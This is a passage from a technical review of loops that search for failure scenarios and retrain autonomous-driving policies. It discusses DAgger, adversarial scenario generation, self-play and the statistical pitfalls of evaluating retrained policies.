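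| Reward, difficult recordings | 88.5 | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Reward, replayed synthetic scenes | 82.6 | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Reward, interactive simulation with varied traffic | 89.0 | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Only the two rows with difficult recordings compare the methods on similar data, and their closed-loop results differ little. Supervised training succeeds in about three more scenes, while training with the reward gives a slightly higher driving score. The large improvement came when the policy could act in simulated traffic, where its actions affected what happened next.

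The comparison does not show how well the loop described here would have done, because its supervised version copied recorded human driving instead of learning from expert responses in the states where the policy failed. A fair test would train a second policy on an expert's responses in the same interactive simulations.

Rewards don't prevent over-braking either. With replayed synthetic scenes, the success rate rose to 87.2%, but progress fell by almost a third and the score in ordinary scenes declined. Interactive simulation with varied traffic achieved a slightly higher success rate without that loss of progress.

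The Huawei system started as a model trained on about 80,000 hours of driving and was retrained on one million generated clips and five million ordinary ones. In simulation, collisions fell by 45.5% across 643 difficult cut-in scenarios and by 24.1% at junctions. In 10,986 ordinary scenarios, collisions with moving road users fell by 13.2%, so there was no sign of forgetting on that measure.

The road test covered about 200 kilometres in Shanghai. The safety driver intervened once with the original model, when it failed to respond to a cut-in, and never with the retrained one. This is very weak evidence of improvement, because a model that needs one intervention per 200 kilometres on average will still complete that distance without one about 37% of the time. The simulated results are much stronger evidence, although they depend on how realistically the simulated traffic behaves.

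In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined reinforcement learning with an adversarial search for physically solvable scenarios in which the policy still fails. They retrained a driving policy separately for each of eight types of traffic conflict, using scenarios from eight routes, and tested it on two others. The average collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. Retraining on scenarios from ChatScene, an earlier generator, reduced it to 13.4%.

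These policies are much simpler than the camera-based models. They take four numbers as input: the distance to the next waypoint, the car's speed, its rate of turning and whether there is a vehicle in front. They cannot detect a car approaching from the side, so some of the gain probably comes from driving more cautiously throughout the conflict. An overall score that also covers task completion rose from 0.525 to 0.898, so the policies probably didn't just learn to stand still. But the reported tests contain only dangerous scenarios, with no matched safe ones for comparison, so they don't measure how often the retrained policies brake unnecessarily.

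## Repeating the search after retraining

Retraining produces a new policy, which may fail in situations that the old one handled. Developers who stop after one pass of search, expert response and retraining have not searched the new policy for failures.

Seyam and colleagues measured how specific failures are to one policy. They generated 50 attack scenes against each of two planners, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, and paired every scene with an evasive path. Retraining DiffusionDrive on its own scenes lowered its closed-loop collision rate by 18.3 percentage points, compared with only 6.7 points when it was retrained on SparseDrive's scenes. SparseDrive also gained most from its own scenes, though by a smaller margin. A retrained planner resembles its predecessor more than DiffusionDrive resembles SparseDrive, so attacks found before retraining probably lose their value more slowly than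 these figures suggest.

### DAgger changes the states, adversarial search changes the scenarios

The standard way to repeat training with an expert is DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do from each of those states.
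4. Add these pairs to the training data and keep all the earlier ones.
5. Train the policy again on the enlarged dataset.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when further rounds no longer help.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, write DAgger's objective as an average over the states that the policy itself reaches. With the scenario written out separately, it becomes

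$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d(\pi_\theta,\,\xi)}\Big[\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o(s)),\ \pi^*(s)\big)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the mix of scenarios $\xi$, $d(\pi_\theta,\xi)$ is the distribution of states the policy reaches in a scenario, $o(s)$ is what its sensors show there, and $\pi^*$ is the expert. Each round of DAgger changes $d$, because the retrained policy drives differently, but leaves $p$ as it was. An adversarial search changes $p$.

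Shah, DeCastro and colleagues (2023), in *Specification-Guided Data Aggregation for Semantically Aware Imitation Learning*, change only the scenarios. In their CARLA experiments, another car rushes through a junction, ignoring the traffic rules. They classify each drive by whether the ego vehicle collides, comes to a full stop or brakes abruptly, which gives $2^3 = 8$ possible outcomes. In each round the policy drives 200 sampled scenarios. The first 100 are random, and Bayesian optimisation chooses the rest to produce outcomes that are still rare in the sample. The expert then drives 100 of the 200 from the start.

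From the second round on, the method favours outcomes on which the policy and the expert disagreed in the previous round. The weight of an outcome is $1 - M/N$, where $N$ is the number of scenarios in which either driver produced it and $M$ is the number in which both did. If the expert produced an outcome in ten scenarios and the policy produced it in eight of those and nowhere else, the weight is 0.2. An outcome that only the policy produced gets a weight of 1.

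For comparison, Shah and colleagues ran a search for any drive that violated at least one of the three properties. It often found the same kind of event, with the car braking abruptly and stopping without a collision in 53% of the resulting expert drives. When the eight outcomes were balanced, that share was 24%. Balancing also helped the policy learn rare events. The expert, a network trained on human driving, braked abruptly and collided without stopping in 20 test drives. The policy trained on balanced data reproduced that outcome in 45% of those drives, while policies trained with three other sampling methods never did. Shah and colleagues wanted to copy the expert faithfully, including its mistakes, so these figures measure accuracy, not safety. Still, the repetition they found suggests that an adversarial search for any crash may keep returning the same one.

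The two kinds of change combine as follows:

| | Scenarios stay the same | A search picks new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The expert drives from the start | Ordinary imitation learning | Shah and colleagues |
| The policy drives and the expert labels its states | DAgger | The full loop |

Suppose the policy has learned to brake for a car cutting in from the left, but brakes half a second late. DAgger lets the policy drive until it is too close behind the other car and collects the expert's label there. But if no scenario contains a car cutting in from the right, DAgger never collects a label for that case. A search finds a scenario with a car from the right, but if the expert then drives the whole scenario, the expert brakes on time and never gets as close to the other car as the late-braking policy will.

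Luo and colleagues come close to the full loop of search and retraining in a closed-loop stage after their main training. The policy drives through the generated scenes with hidden pedestrians, and the rule-based expert supplies a plan from each state the policy reaches near the crossing point. The pedestrian starts moving when the ego vehicle reaches a certain position, so the policy cannot avoid the encounter by arriving at a different time. But this stage reuses the 381 pairs of training scenes from the earlier stage, so it finds new states only within existing scenarios.

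### A failure map decides what to generate next

Their main method does change the scenarios from round to round. Luo and colleagues divide the pedestrian scenes into four groups, or bins, by the time-to-collision when the pedestrian becomes visible, from 1.1 to 2 seconds. After every round, the retrained model plans its path through 200 fixed development scenes, 50 per bin. A scene counts as a failure if any plan made around the time the pedestrian appears would hit the pedestrian. The four failure rates form the failure map, which sets each bin's share of the next round's scenes:

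$$q_{r+1}(b) = \frac{\max\{m_r(b),\ 0.05\}}{\sum_{b'}\max\{m_r(b'),\ 0.05\}}$$

Here $m_r(b)$ is the failure rate in bin $b$ after round $r$. The floor of 0.05 ensures that some scenes still come from bins the model handles well, where its performance might otherwise decline.

With invented failure rates and the 400 new dangerous scenes that each later round adds, the formula works out like this:

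| Bin | Failure rate | After the floor | Share | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 57.1% | 229 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.30 | 28.6% | 114 |
| Moderate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9.5% | 38 |
| Easiest | 0.00 | 0.05 | 4.8% | 19 |

This method is coarser than optimisers that search for failures one scenario at a time. The map determines how many scenes of each difficulty to build, but the method does not search within a bin for the worst scene.

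The first round has no map yet and spreads 500 scenes evenly. Each later round starts from the model kept in the previous one and mixes in a few old scenes. Luo and colleagues tested every retained model on 200 separate scenes:

| After round | ReCogDrive, collision-free rate | AutoVLA, collision-free rate | ReCogDrive, plans that shorten when the pedestrian appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.390 | 0.261 | 4.5% |
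| 1 | 0.667 | 0.396 | 19.0% |
| 2 | 0.708 | 0.519 | 17.5% |
| 3 | 0.751 | 0.544 | 16.5% |
| 4 | 0.746 | 0.578 | 14.0% |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.579 | 18.5% |

Almost three-quarters of ReCogDrive's improvement came in the first round, before the failure map had any influence. After the third round, the changes were smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of test scenes. Four further rounds did not improve the model's reaction to the pedestrian (last column). They mostly strengthened its tendency to slow down before the parked vehicle, which the labels already taught well.

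To find out whether the map itself helps, Luo and colleagues trained ReCogDrive with other ways of dividing up the scenes and compared the results after equal numbers of training steps:

| How the scenes were divided | 40,000 steps | 60,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map updated every round | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.721 | 0.751 |
| Map from round 1, never updated | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
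| Equal quotas, several rounds | 0.667 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| Random, several rounds | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| Equal quotas, all in one stage | 0.627 | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.695 |
| Random, all in one stage | 0.640 | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.676 |

With equal quotas, splitting the training into rounds made almost no difference to the final result (0.691 against 0.695). Rounds helped only when the developers used them to test the model and redirect the data. This outperformed equal quotas by six percentage points, which is reasonable evidence for doing it. The evidence for updating the map is weaker, because the updated map outperforms the frozen one only at the last measurement, by 2.8 points, and Luo and colleagues report one result per scheme.

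Another round can also make the policy worse. Luo and colleagues normally replace the current model only if the new one scores higher on the development scenes. When they accepted every new model, the fourth round lowered the collision-free rate on the test scenes from 0.751 to 0.701.

After training on stop signs, both models stopped less reliably if they had trained on pedestrians first, possibly for different reasons. AutoVLA's rate of correct stops was still rising after four rounds (32%, 36%, 50%, 60%), so it may have needed more rounds. ReCogDrive stayed at 33–36% from the second round on, and its collision-free rate with pedestrians fell to 0.669 before mostly recovering. The stop rates come from ten approaches at two junctions, too few to estimate the size of the difference.

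### The developers chose the kinds of scenario in advance

Luo and colleagues decided before the first round that the scenes would contain a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. The failure map can show that a model succeeds at 1.8 seconds and fails at 1.2, but not that it also fails with cyclists, because no bin contains a cyclist. KING and the other optimisers have the same limit, however often developers repeat the search.

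Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, try to let the policy's own behaviour suggest the next scenarios. They argue that a crash score is a poor guide, since two crashes with the same score can have different causes: in one the policy notices the other car too late, and in the other it sees the car and steers erratically. SPHINX examines each frame of a failed drive for four things:

- which parts of the image influenced the decision;
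- how much of that influence came from irrelevant regions such as the sky or buildings;
- how uncertain the policy was;
- how abruptly its commands changed.

A vision-language model writes a diagnosis from this evidence, and a language model uses the diagnosis to change the scenario. If the policy detected a stationary bus but failed to brake, for instance, the next scenarios focus on obstacles and partly hidden objects. After retraining, new drives supply the evidence for the next round.

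Do and colleagues report that their approach produces more robust policies than earlier scenario generators did. It could find scenarios outside a fixed list of types, though only ones the simulator can build. Its weak point is the diagnosis, because a language model can write a convincing but wrong explanation of a crash. Rerunning the pipeline with the explanations shuffled between crashes would show how much the explanations contribute.

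### Attacking the retrained policy afresh

Hanselmann and colleagues retrained their planner on KING's scenarios and then tested it on attacks that KING had computed against the original planner. As with the expert's drives, a change of timing may be enough to pass that test. Attacks computed against the retrained planner are harder to withstand.

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, ran this harder test on a small imitation-trained policy that follows another car on a motorway. The policy receives its own speed, the speed difference and the time gap to the car in front, and controls only the accelerator and brake. The adversary drives the car in front and learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

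$$r = \min\left(\frac{1}{t_h},\ 100\right)$$

where $t_h$ is the time gap in seconds. A gap of two seconds earns 0.5 and a gap of a tenth of a second earns 10. Kuutti and colleagues limited the adversary's speed and braking so that the car behind could always avoid a crash.

During retraining, both drivers learn at once. No expert labels the dangerous moments. The policy instead adjusts its parameters to increase the adversary's training loss, and a penalty keeps its actions close to those of the original policy:

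$$L = -L_{\text{adversary}} + \lambda\,\big|a - a_{\text{original}}\big|$$

In most versions, the policy trains against several adversaries in parallel, each of which develops its own strategy. Kuutti and colleagues then froze each finished policy, trained five new adversaries against it for 2,500 drives each, and counted the collisions:

| Policy | Collisions per 2,500 drives against new adversaries | Average time gap in ordinary traffic | Collisions in ordinary traffic |
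|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation policy | 800 | 2.0 s | 0 |
| One fixed adversary, no penalty | 0 | 21.1 s | 0 |
| One fixed adversary | 2,490 | 3.3 s | 55 |
| One adapting adversary | 1,150 | 2.0 s | 0 |
| 5 adapting adversaries | 456 | 2.0 s | 0 |
| 10 adapting adversaries | 224 | 2.0 s | 0 |
| 25 adapting adversaries | 78 | 2.0 s | 0 |
| 50 adapting adversaries | 320 | 2.0 s | 0 |

Training against one fixed adversary was worse than no retraining, since the new adversaries caused a crash in nearly every drive. The policy trained against one adapting adversary is more worrying, because it drove normally in ordinary traffic and would have passed the usual checks, yet it was easier to attack than the policy it replaced. Only training against a variety of adversaries made the policy more robust. A fresh attack is not a sufficient test by itself either, because the policy in the row with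 no collisions avoided crashes by staying almost 600 metres behind the car in front.

The decline from 25 to 50 adversaries may come from the fixed training budget. Each version had 2,500 training drives in total, so with 50 adversaries, each adversary had about 50 drives to learn. The number of drives also matters in the final test. Against the best policy, new adversaries needed 1,146 drives on average to cause their first collision, so a test that stopped after 1,000 drives would have made the policy look close to perfect.

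ARC shows that a policy can defeat the attacks it trained on and become more vulnerable to others, but it is an old result on a policy with three inputs, and its retraining does not use expert labels. Seyam and colleagues' tests do not show how often this happens to a camera-based planner retrained on expert paths, because the benchmarks they use were not built to attack the retrained planners. A second attack with their method should be practical, because retraining changes only the planning part of the network and their stand-in could use the retrained part.

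### Attackers that adapt in every round

Recent work on adversarial training mostly uses reinforcement learning, but some of it deals directly with the problem of outdated attacks. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which refits the attacker as the policy improves. Its ideal attacker chooses a path $Y$ for another vehicle with probability

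$$P(Y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_0(Y)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{J(\pi, Y)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $P_0$ is how likely the path is in ordinary traffic, $J$ is the total reward the current policy earns when it meets that path, $\tau$ sets how strongly the attacker favours damaging paths, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose ordinary traffic follows a harmless path 99% of the time, giving the policy a reward of 10, and cuts in 1% of the time, giving it a reward of 0. With $\tau = 2$, the attacker chooses the cut-in 60% of the time. If retraining raises the policy's reward on the cut-in to 8, the attacker chooses it less than 3% of the time. With more paths available, the attacker would shift to those on which the policy still earns little reward. The reward also depends on staying on the road and making progress, so the attacker can expose failures other than collisions.

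ADV-0 approximates this attacker in two steps. It first estimates the reward for each candidate path from the policy's most recent drives, which avoids running a full simulation every time. It then trains the path generator to produce paths with lower estimated rewards more often. The second step matters more as the policy improves, because sampling from the original traffic model then rarely produces the policy's remaining failures.

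*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that such joint development makes a policy learn general skills instead of overfitting to a fixed set of scenarios. In the ARC results, however, one adapting adversary left the policy more vulnerable than before. Adaptation also doesn't guarantee a low crash rate. After the most successful version of Mei and colleagues' adversarial training, the policy still crashed in 31.37% of adversarial scenarios and 11.80% of normal ones.

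The board game Go has a longer record of attack and defence. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that used groups of stones forming a loop to beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training, and the retrained networks defended well against the original attacker. For *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained new attackers. One beat the network of December 2023 in 91% of games with a trick that involved no loop, although it worked less well when KataGo searched more positions per move. Another beat the network of May 2024 in 56% of games with a new version of the loop attack, even when KataGo searched many positions per move.

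Driving policies may be easier to defend than Go programs, because an attacking car has to obey physics and leave the policy a way to avoid a collision, while a Go attacker can play any legal move. But the Go developers had much more data and a perfect simulator, and their defence against a known attack still failed against a closely related one.

### Self-play as a source of variety

Rowe and colleagues get changing scenarios without designing an adversary. In their simulator, Gigapixel, the policy under training drives every vehicle in the scene, so the surrounding traffic changes as the policy does.

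Rowe and colleagues first train a small teacher by reinforcement learning on the true positions of all road users, for 25 billion steps. Each simulated driver gets its own reward weights, so some drive cautiously and others aggressively. A camera-based student then learns from the teacher by DAgger. At each state the student reaches, the simulator copies the scene and the teacher drives on from there, producing a target path for every vehicle. A scene with ten vehicles therefore provides ten training examples per step instead of one. Finally, they adapt the student's vision from Gigapixel's simple boxes to real camera images.

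They compared three ways of training the same planner and tested the results in HUGSIM, where the HD-Score here runs from 0 to 100:

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without DAgger | 45.2 | 22.7 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 18.6 |
| DAgger, policy drives one car | 61.8 | 32.0 | 15.1 | 24.3 | 30.1 |
| DAgger with self-play | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |

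Most of the improvement came from DAgger. Self-play added about three points on average, all from the easy and medium scenarios. In the hard and extreme scenarios, where other vehicles behave more aggressively, it made little difference or lowered the score. This fits the training method, since the simulated drivers merge and yield in many different ways, but their goal is to reach their destinations, not to cause crashes.

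A larger planner trained by self-play also did worse in the extreme scenarios than a version trained on human recordings (21.6 against 32.5). Rowe and colleagues attribute this to the human-trained version driving fast enough to outrun its attackers. The self-play planner gives way and often gets stuck, but its average collision speed is 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the human-trained version. Self-play also leaves out many road hazards. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements, and the simulator contains no debris or bad weather. Self-play could widen the range of ordinary encounters in the regular data, while an adversarial search supplies the emergencies.

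### What companies say about their own loops

Baidu, which had logged more than 390 million kilometres of automated driving by October 2026, can do the retesting half of the loop in its Apollo World simulator. Engineers can replay a recorded event and vary it to check whether they have fixed a known problem. They can also run the driving software on whole simulated trips, in which an early decision affects the traffic it meets later. Baidu says it is still exploring ways to learn from simulated experience, and it does not report an automatic cycle that finds failures, labels them and retrains the policy.

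Waymo presented its own simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. Baidu counts it among the systems closest to Apollo World because both generate sensor data and let the car's decisions affect what happens next. Such a simulator makes the loop possible, but its existence is not evidence that Waymo retrains on the failures it finds there.

Baidu also says it does not yet have a reliable way to tell whether a simulated crash was the policy's mistake or was caused by another road user behaving unrealistically. Any automatic loop would face this problem, and without a solution, each round of retraining could teach the policy to avoid dangers that exist only in the simulator.

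## Measured effects on situations not used in training

Researchers test a retrained policy on situations absent from its training data to see whether it has learned to handle a kind of danger or only the particular crashes it was trained on. The tests range from unseen scenarios made by the same generator to trials with a van in a car park. The gains are less consistent in tests that differ more from the training scenarios.

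### Unseen scenarios from the same generator

A 2022 experiment by Hanselmann and colleagues is still useful because it includes a control that some later studies lack. They used their search method, KING, to attack the planner AIM-BEV in four CARLA towns. They kept about 300 crashes that their expert could avoid, using 80% as critical training data and the other 60 or so for testing. The two groups shared no starting positions for the ego vehicle. They then retrained the planner in three ways: on regular data alone, on critical data alone and on both.

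| Retraining data | Collisions, unseen KING scenarios | Collisions, hand-written scenarios | Route completion, hand-written | Driving score, hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% | 93.9% | 86.7 |
| Regular only | 57.1% | 19.5% | 95.7% | 86.9 |
| Critical only | 28.6% | 6.1% | 91.9% | 88.4 |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% | 94.4% | 90.2 |

Retraining on both regular and critical data reduced the collision rate in the unseen KING scenarios by 71.4 percentage points. Retraining on regular data alone, which included no KING scenarios, reduced it by 42.9 points, or 60% of that drop. The critical data accounts for only the remaining 28.6 points.

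That is still a large effect, since it halves the control's collision rate. With about 60 test scenarios, the standard error of the difference is roughly nine points, so the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 45 points. The planner's collision rate was identical with all three evaluation seeds, but that doesn't show how much a second training run would have differed.

### Why past failures make a biased test

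The original planner's collision rate was 100% because the researchers kept only scenarios in which it had crashed. Any change to the planner could therefore only lower the rate or leave it the same.

Suppose two policies are equally safe. Each crashes in 200 of 1,000 scenarios, and 80 scenarios defeat both. A researcher who tests them on the 200 scenarios in which the old policy crashed will measure a collision rate of 100% for the old policy and 40% for the new one. If the researcher picks the 200 in which the new policy crashed, the old policy looks safer by the same margin. In general, the test measures

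$$P(\text{new crashes}\mid\text{old crashed})=\frac{P(\text{both crash})}{P(\text{old crashes})}$$

This equals 100% only if the new policy crashes everywhere the old one did.

This problem is closely related to regression to the mean. *A Hierarchical Bayes Approach to Adjust for Selection Bias in Before-After Analyses* (2017) explains regression to the mean with road-safety programmes. If a city selects the roads with the most deaths, it partly selects roads that had an unlucky year. Deaths on those roads then tend to fall even if the programme does nothing, while deaths on the remaining roads tend to rise. The remaining roads correspond to the 120 scenarios in the example above where only the new policy crashes, all of which are left out of a test on old failures.

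The old policy's crash may repeat exactly in a simulator, so it may not be due to chance. But KING's adversarial cars follow fixed paths, so retraining on almost any data can change the ego vehicle's timing enough to avoid them. Hanselmann and colleagues therefore included a control retrained on regular data.

Researchers can also avoid the bias by choosing test scenarios without looking at any policy's results. Luo and colleagues chose their 200 test scenes this way, from 20 recorded locations that supplied no training data. ReCogDrive's collision-free rate on these scenes, which is therefore free of this bias, rose from 39.0% before retraining to 76.5% after five rounds. Resampling the 20 locations gave 95% intervals of 35.8–42.6% before and 72.4–80.5% after, so the improvement is too large to be explained by chance in which locations were chosen. However, every test scene involves a person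 stepping out from behind a parked vehicle.

Choosing among several trained versions is a milder form of selection. If five checkpoints are equally good and the error in each benchmark score has a standard deviation of three points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Using a separate development set, as Luo and colleagues did, keeps this bias out of the final result.

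### Hand-written scenarios

The hand-written scenarios in KING's experiment differ more from the training data. They are 82 routes, each 80–100 metres long, through busy junctions where several vehicles enter from different directions at once. All the routes are in a fifth CARLA town, where KING generated no scenarios.

The planner's collision rate in this town fell from 17.5% to 8.1%, or from about 14 routes to about seven. A control given further training on regular data did not improve (19.5%). The gain therefore came from the critical data, not from the selection effect that produced most of the apparent gain on KING's own scenarios. Hanselmann and colleagues chose this town because it was the hardest in preliminary experiments, but if that had biased the comparison much, the control should have improved too.

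The difference between the control and the planner trained on both kinds of data is only about nine routes, a little more than two standard errors. The planner trained on critical data alone had even fewer collisions but completed less of its routes, so the planner trained on both had the better driving score. The experiment is evidence that what a planner learns from one pattern of traffic can carry over to another. Because AIM-BEV receives the true positions of other vehicles, the experiment leaves open whether the improvement would hold if the camera images changed.

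### A different renderer and a closed-loop benchmark

Theocharous and colleagues retrained two camera-based planners, UniAD and SparseDrive, on their CriticalScenes data, then tested them in the closed-loop benchmark NeuroNCAP. NeuroNCAP reconstructs its scenes with a different method, so a planner that had only adapted to the visual flaws of the training images should gain little.

| Planner | Oncoming | Stationary | Crossing | Overall collision rate |
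|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, retrained | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, new templates only | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
| SparseDrive, new templates and retraining | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |

SparseDrive improved in all three kinds of encounter, and its collision rate fell by almost half. UniAD, trained on similar data, barely improved. It got better at avoiding stationary vehicles but collided more often with oncoming and crossing ones, even though 39 of its 100 critical training scenarios required swerving around a head-on threat and another 25 involved crossing traffic.

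In open-loop tests, by contrast, UniAD improved more than SparseDrive. On 20 CriticalScenes scenarios from locations not used for retraining, UniAD's planned collision rate at three seconds fell from 9.6% to 3.6%, and its distance from the expert's path fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0. SparseDrive's planned collision rate fell from 10.8% to 7.7%, but its planned path moved further from the expert's.

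UniAD's original plans were 7.2 metres from the expert's path after one second. Even the hardest braking changes a car's position by less than five metres in that time, so a missed emergency manoeuvre cannot explain the whole error. UniAD probably planned badly on these rendered scenes in general. If so, much of its open-loop improvement came from adapting to them, which would not help in NeuroNCAP.

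Theocharous and colleagues also hypothesise that the difference between the planners arose because SparseDrive had received nine new templates for evasive manoeuvres, whereas UniAD, which has no template paths, had to learn the manoeuvres through changes to its parameters alone. The new templates are not sufficient, since they raised the collision rate when used without retraining. Testing whether they are necessary would require retraining SparseDrive with only its original 18 templates, a run that the published comparison does not include.

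Better perception is unlikely to explain SparseDrive's gain, because the share of unobstructed views in which it detected the threatening vehicle rose only from 93.5% to 96.7%.

Each planner completed 2,000 runs, made up of 100 random variations of each of only 20 scenario combinations. The runs therefore give a precise estimate for those combinations but a much rougher one for staged collisions in general. Theocharous and colleagues did not retrain a planner on regular data alone, as Hanselmann and colleagues did, so some of SparseDrive's improvement may come from a general change in driving style. They also chose the checkpoint after which closed-loop performance declined, which may have added a few points but is very unlikely to have added all 24. The benchmark's renderer was not used in training, but the dangers are similar. Both the training scenarios and the benchmark use scenes from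 nuScenes and contain vehicles that block, cross or approach along the ego vehicle's path.

### Fail2Drive: new kinds of hazard

A harder test is whether a policy can handle a type of hazard it has never encountered. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a benchmark that tests this in the CARLA simulator. Its 200 routes, averaging 219 metres, form 100 pairs. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other contains an altered version at the same place with the same surrounding traffic. For example, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, or a parked car stands at an unusual angle. Because so little else changes, a difference in the results is probably due to the alteration.

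The 17 types of altered scenario fall into four categories:

- **Robustness:** something irrelevant appears, such as a traffic cone in the next lane, and the car should drive on.
- **Visual, steering:** the car has to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle or layout.
- **Visual, speed:** the car has to slow down or stop for something that looks unfamiliar.
- **Behaviour:** the car needs a response that standard CARLA data rarely contains, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road.

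The benchmark's rules prohibit training on its routes, scenarios or new objects. To check that the altered routes are solvable, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the rule-based expert PDM-Lite to cover them. It succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the altered ones, so impossible scenarios cannot explain why a policy does much worse on the altered routes.

*BLUE* (2026), a study of driving models that also uses the benchmark, gives the formula for the loss from an alteration:

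$$\Delta = 100\times\frac{M_{\text{altered}}-M_{\text{familiar}}}{M_{\text{familiar}}}$$

where $M$ is the success rate or another score. SimLingo succeeded on 79.3% of familiar routes and 55.0% of altered ones, a relative loss of 30.6%. Across the seven learned models that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested, the average loss was 22.8%. The largest, 31.8%, belonged to PlanT 2.0, which receives the true positions of all objects. Seeing the hazard is evidently not enough. In one case, the model TransFuser++ detected the vehicle blocking its road and still planned to continue at full speed.

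### RoG-DAgger on familiar and unfamiliar scenarios

Zhong and colleagues tested whether RoG-DAgger, which retrains SimLingo without an adversarial search, narrows this gap. The training routes contained 26 scenario types and did not overlap with the routes of any test benchmark.

The table also includes a policy trained with TakeVLA's takeover rules but without reinforcement learning. It started from the same network and used the same collection routes and training procedure as RoG-DAgger, so it is the closest control.

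| Benchmark and measure | SimLingo | TakeVLA's rules | RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 85.1 | 87.6 | 90.1 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 67.3% | 67.4% | 73.3% |
| Longest6 v2, driving score | 22 | 36 | 45 |
| Longest6 v2, route completion | 70% | 83% | 83% |
| Fail2Drive, success on familiar routes | 79.3% | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| Fail2Drive, success on altered routes | 55.0% | 58.3% | 63.0% |

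Bench2Drive tests familiar kinds of scenario on short routes. Routes in Longest6 v2 are about ten times as long, and mistakes compound because each violation multiplies the score by a penalty. RoG-DAgger doubled SimLingo's score on Longest6 v2. TakeVLA's simpler rules achieved more than half of that gain, so much of it seems to come from training on the policy's own mistakes in general.

The SimLingo figures are published results for a version that uses an older vision-language model. Zhong and colleagues used a newer one for RoG-DAgger, so the differences in the table reflect both retraining and the change of model. Retraining raised the success rate on Bench2Drive by 6.5 points with the older model and by 8.1 with the newer one, so the change of model does not explain those gains. They did not test retraining separately from the change of model on Longest6 or Fail2Drive.

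On Fail2Drive, the success rate rose by eight points on the altered routes and by one point on the familiar ones. A policy that had memorised its training scenarios would have shown the opposite pattern. The relative drop in success rate caused by the alterations shrank from 30.6% to 21.5%, close to the average for the seven models in the original test.

Eight points on 100 altered routes amount to about eight routes. The sampling error of a single success rate on that many routes is about five points, and the three training runs of RoG-DAgger varied with a standard deviation of 2.6. The improvement is likely to be real, but its size is uncertain. Its distribution over the four categories is more revealing. Here the score is the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate:

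| Category of altered route | SimLingo | RoG-DAgger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 31.2 | 62.0 | +30.8 |
| Visual, speed | 71.1 | 81.2 | +10.1 |
| Visual, steering | 45.9 | 51.3 | +5.4 |
| Robustness | 86.8 | 80.7 | −6.1 |

The largest gain is in situations that require an unfamiliar response. RoG-DAgger succeeded on 80% of the completely blocked roads, although its training routes contained none. SimLingo often drove into the blocking vehicle without slowing down. Zhong and colleagues suspect that labels from the seconds before a crash taught the policy a general rule of slowing down when something blocks its path.

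In another scenario, construction work blocks the left side of the lane and the right side is free. SimLingo steers left towards oncoming traffic, then hits a warning sign while trying to get out of the way. It may have learned to pass on the left because construction sites in its training data are mostly on the right. The retrained policy passes on the right.

The policy became worse on the routes where it should have kept driving. Zhong and colleagues think it runs out of time because it is too cautious near construction sites with an unusual layout. This resembles the over-braking that Luo and colleagues observed with parked vehicles. A test of only dangerous scenarios would have missed both problems.

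RoG-DAgger still handled some hazards poorly. In the wall scenario, a large wall blocks the road, and four of the five walls carry a full-size picture of a road. RoG-DAgger succeeded at one of the five walls, while the four strongest models in the original Fail2Drive test all scored zero. Results for individual scenario types are hard to interpret because each has so few routes. In one type, for example, RoG-DAgger did better on the altered routes (60%) than on the familiar ones (40%).

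Everything in Fail2Drive still takes place in CARLA, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that its results carry over to real roads.

### Gains in open loop can become losses in closed loop

A test can also differ from training in who controls the car. In the main experiment by Luo and colleagues, the models planned from positions on the expert's path, and AutoVLA's collision-free rate rose from 26.1% to 57.9%. The researchers then let the models control the car in 163 of the test scenes and in the matched versions without a pedestrian. The model made a new plan every half second, and the simulator carried out the plan's first step.

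A safe passage means the ego vehicle gets past the pedestrian's crossing point without hitting anything, leaving its lane, or otherwise ending the run early.

| Model | Training | Hit the pedestrian | Safe passage | Progress without a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Original | 35.6% | 59.5% | 0.948 |
| | After open-loop stage | 74.9% | 22.7% | 0.978 |
| | After closed-loop stage | 12.3% | 78.5% | 0.915 |
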